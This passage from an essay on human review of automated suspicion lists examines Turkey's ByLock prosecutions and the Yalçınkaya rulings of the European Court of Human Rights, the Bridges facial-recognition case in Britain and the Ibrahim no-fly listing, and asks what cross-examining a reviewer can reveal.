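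The chief prosecutor blamed the false entries on a software developer who had worked for the state research council and had apparently fled the country. The prosecutor described the app as part of the Gülen movement's plot, according to *FETÖ installed ByLock on 11,480 smartphones without user permission* (2017) in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah. This is similar to blaming a single employee, except that the person blamed was an outsider. Even if the prosecutor was right about the plot, the developer hadn't decided to treat a connection as proof of terrorism.

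### "Hello teacher"

In 2017 a court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher in Kayseri, to six years and three months in prison. The decisive evidence in the courts' rulings was his use of ByLock. The courts also cited his account at a bank linked to the Gülen movement and his membership of a trade union and an association, though the government later accepted that these would not have been enough on their own to convict him.

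The judges who convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya didn't know what he had written on ByLock. A regional appeal court asked the police for his messages and contacts, then ruled without waiting for the answer. The Court of Cassation decided that this hadn't affected the outcome. The police produced their report in October 2020, after the conviction had become final. It listed six contacts, one message sent and one received. He had written "Hello, I am Yüksel Yalçınkaya" to another teacher, and a different teacher had written "Hello teacher" to him. The report also contained emails forwarded to him and others, which mainly praised the movement and described its hardships, encouraged fundraising or criticised the government.

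The judges, like the ministry's analyst, decided without waiting to see the messages. They had far more time than he did and the authority to acquit, but in practice they treated the list as settling the case.

The European Court of Human Rights found three violations, the first of the rule that nobody may be punished without a law. Turkish law required proof that a member of a terrorist organisation had joined knowingly and willingly and shared its aims. The Turkish courts created "an almost automatic presumption of guilt" by inferring all of this from a person's use of an app, regardless of what they used it for.

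The trial was also unfair. Yalçınkaya had asked for the raw data from the server and for independent experts to examine it, and the courts never explained why he could have neither. The European judges accepted that there could be good reasons to withhold the data, which included information on many other suspects. But they held that when the defence can't test evidence directly, the courts must examine it more closely. Using his union and association membership against him also violated his freedom of association.

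Two of the ministry's possible defences, the presumption of good faith and a judge's order, were not enough to settle this case. The European judges assumed that public authorities act in good faith and saw no objective sign that the intelligence agency had done otherwise, but they still asked whether anyone had checked its data. A magistrate had authorised an examination of the data in December 2016. By then the agency had held it for months, and the authorities had already used it to arrest people, including Yalçınkaya. The judges found nothing to suggest that the magistrate had reviewed how the agency collected it.

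Deference did more harm in the Turkish courts, which accepted without thorough examination the agency's claim that only members used ByLock. The agency had some evidence for this. It said that about 15 million of the 17 million messages it recovered concerned the organisation's activities, and the European judges agreed that using the app could suggest some connection with the movement. But a minority of very active members could have written most of those messages, and for about two years anyone could download ByLock from public app stores or websites. Defence experts also pointed out that ordinary messaging apps had many of the features said to make ByLock suspicious, such as encryption and self-deleting messages.

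Turkish judges had reasons not to question the ByLock evidence, since an acquittal would have meant contradicting the intelligence agency while colleagues were in prison. Yalçınkaya cited an October 2016 press statement in which the deputy head of the council that oversees judges called ByLock "our strongest evidence" and said that only members could use it. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Evidence to Assumption* (2026) reports that the European Court of Human Rights has found that 3,851 people were unlawfully detained in Turkey, including 1,225 former judges and prosecutors.

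Checking the list more carefully would have saved İper but not Yalçınkaya. The European judges had no sufficient reason to doubt that Yalçınkaya had used ByLock, because two separate sets of records agreed. No particular official's approval of his name seems to have made a difference. Human review failed later, when Turkish judges convicted him on the basis of the agency's general theory about everyone who used the app.

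### A second conviction and thousands of judgments

The European Court of Human Rights said the best remedy would be to reopen Yalçınkaya's case if he asked for it. In September 2024, a court in Kayseri convicted him again. The Stockholm Center for Freedom reported in *Legal community outraged as Turkish court ignores ECtHR ruling on teacher* that he received the same sentence. The conviction was still open to appeal in June 2025.

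His victory was more useful to other people, at least on paper. The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment Yuksel Yalcinkaya v. Turkiye* (2023), a press release, noted that the authorities had identified around 100,000 ByLock users and that about 8,500 similar applications were already waiting. The judges told Turkey to fix the underlying problem. They have since applied the ruling to large groups:

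| Judgments | People | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2023** | 1 | Fair trial, no punishment without law, freedom of association |
| **July 2025** | 239 | Fair trial and no punishment without law |
| **December 2025** | 2,420 | Fair trial for 852, no punishment without law for 1,568 |
| **September 2026** | 947 | Fair trial for 591, no punishment without law for 11, both for 345 |

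*AİHM’den Türkiye aleyhine emsal karar* (2026), a report by Samanyolu Haber, a news site linked to the Gülen movement, gave the breakdown for September 2026. The total is 3,607 people, less than 4% of those the authorities had identified as users, though not all of those users went to prison.

The December judgments awarded no damages. Ufuk Yeşil, the former Turkish prosecutor who wrote the Völkerrechtsblog article, also criticises the European judges for dealing with thousands of people through template texts and lists of names. This method is awkward in judgments that condemn convictions for lacking individual assessment, but the applicants were complaining of the same defect, and hearing each case separately would have taken many more years. It is a bigger weakness that the successful applicants still have to go back to Turkish courts.

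Some of those courts have changed their approach. In June 2025 the Council of Europe's committee of governments that monitors compliance welcomed Court of Cassation decisions that properly examined whether defendants had the necessary intent, and asked Turkey for more examples, particularly from trial courts (*H46-41 Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye (Application No. 15669/20)*, 2025). Turkey's Constitutional Court has also faulted a conviction based mainly on ByLock. Judges may still use the evidence, but they must explain how it proves that the defendant knowingly took part in the organisation and contributed to it (Stockholm Center for Freedom, *Turkey’s Constitutional Court faults Gülen-linked conviction based mainly on ByLock app use*).

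A duty to explain a decision is harder to satisfy with a click than a duty to approve it. Written reasons don't always prevent abuse, since officials in Xinjiang also recorded reasons for interning people. But in Turkey, a higher court can read the judge's reasons and overturn the conviction.

For people whose cases are already closed, changes in new trials may come too late. Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026) reported that an independent member of parliament was calling for a law to give retrials to everyone convicted on this basis.

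A later case suggests that the list wasn't the underlying problem. Şaban Yasak, who had supervised students in a Gülen-linked education network, was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison. According to Yeşil's *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent* (2026), the evidence consisted of witness testimony, employment records, phone contacts and banking transactions, including a deposit of 2,000 Turkish lira. In May 2026 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that this conviction also violated the rule against punishment without law, because the Turkish courts hadn't shown that he knew of the organisation's violent aims and intended to support them.

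The dissenting judges argued that the majority was reassessing the evidence, which national courts normally do. If the majority was right, Turkish judges made the same mistake with human witnesses that they had made with the ByLock list. The mistake didn't require software or data matching, though these made it much easier to repeat on a large scale.

### A shopper in Cardiff

In Britain, a man who wasn't on any list won a case in which the police had relied on a human check. South Wales Police used live facial recognition in Cardiff. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had scanned his face twice, once while he was out before Christmas in 2017 and once at a protest a few months later. No officer had stopped him, and the software was designed to delete the data of people who didn't match.

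One of Bridges's arguments concerned the equality duty, which requires British public authorities to consider how their policies might lead to discrimination. He said the force had never properly investigated whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The first court to hear the case rejected his claim in 2019, partly because an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it.

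The Court of Appeal reversed the lower court's decision in *Bridges v. South Wales Police* (2020). It held that the officer's check didn't satisfy the equality duty, which depended on what the force had done to investigate the risk of bias. The judges added that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying faces. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of the software's training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found the refusal understandable but held that it didn't excuse the force from its duty.

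The judges held that the force's rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that its assessment of the privacy risks was inadequate. They didn't find that the software was biased, and Bridges didn't have to prove that it was.

The human check therefore helped the force in the first court but failed on appeal, because Bridges was challenging how the force had introduced the whole system. An officer who rejects a bad match can protect the person in front of the camera, but he can't tell the force how often the software misidentifies Black women. The teacher's lawyer could likewise ask whether the ministry had tested its model on the slang and dialects of the people it monitors, since eleven seconds of human review would not make up for a lack of testing.

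Bridges also had an advantage that people on secret lists lack. The police used the cameras openly, and because the system scanned everyone who walked past, he could challenge it without proving that his name was on a watchlist.

### Someone to put under oath

When the reviewer who listed someone can be identified, lawyers can question him, which sometimes exposes a mistake. According to the trial judge's findings in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), the FBI agent whose wrongly ticked box put a Stanford doctoral student on a list learned of his mistake only when lawyers questioned him before the trial, more than eight years after he made it. No internal check had alerted him, and the government had spent much of that time resisting her lawsuit.

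In this case, an individual employee's error did explain why she was listed, and identifying him solved the case. No software had suggested her name, so the court had no threshold to examine.

Questioning a witness is much less useful if he never saw the evidence. The Turkish government argued that Yalçınkaya could have questioned an expert appointed by the appeal court. The European Court of Human Rights noted that this expert had examined only the reports and records already in the file, not the raw data that Yalçınkaya wanted checked. The ministry's analyst has the same limitation, since he can repeat the model's summary of the teacher's message but can't say whether the summary was fair.

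The reviewer is unlikely to remember the woman challenging her listing. He clears 400 flags a shift over 220 shifts a year, or 88,000 flags annually. Her lawyer would learn more by asking how he usually works: whether he ever requests the original messages, what his supervisor says about rejections, and whether anyone has told him how often the model is wrong. The ministry might try to avoid those questions by claiming that his identity is secret, though a judge could let him testify anonymously. It might also send a manager who knows the rules but has never cleared a flag.

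The analyst has an obvious reason to say that he considers every case carefully, since he could lose his job for admitting otherwise. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court largely accepted a judge's statement that a risk score hadn't determined the sentence. The teacher's lawyer would want evidence to check the analyst's testimony against, such as the records of each review that European passenger data units must keep under *Ligue des droits humains*. If he testifies that he reads the messages but the log shows that he requested only three in a year, the judge can rely on that evidence instead of a presumption.
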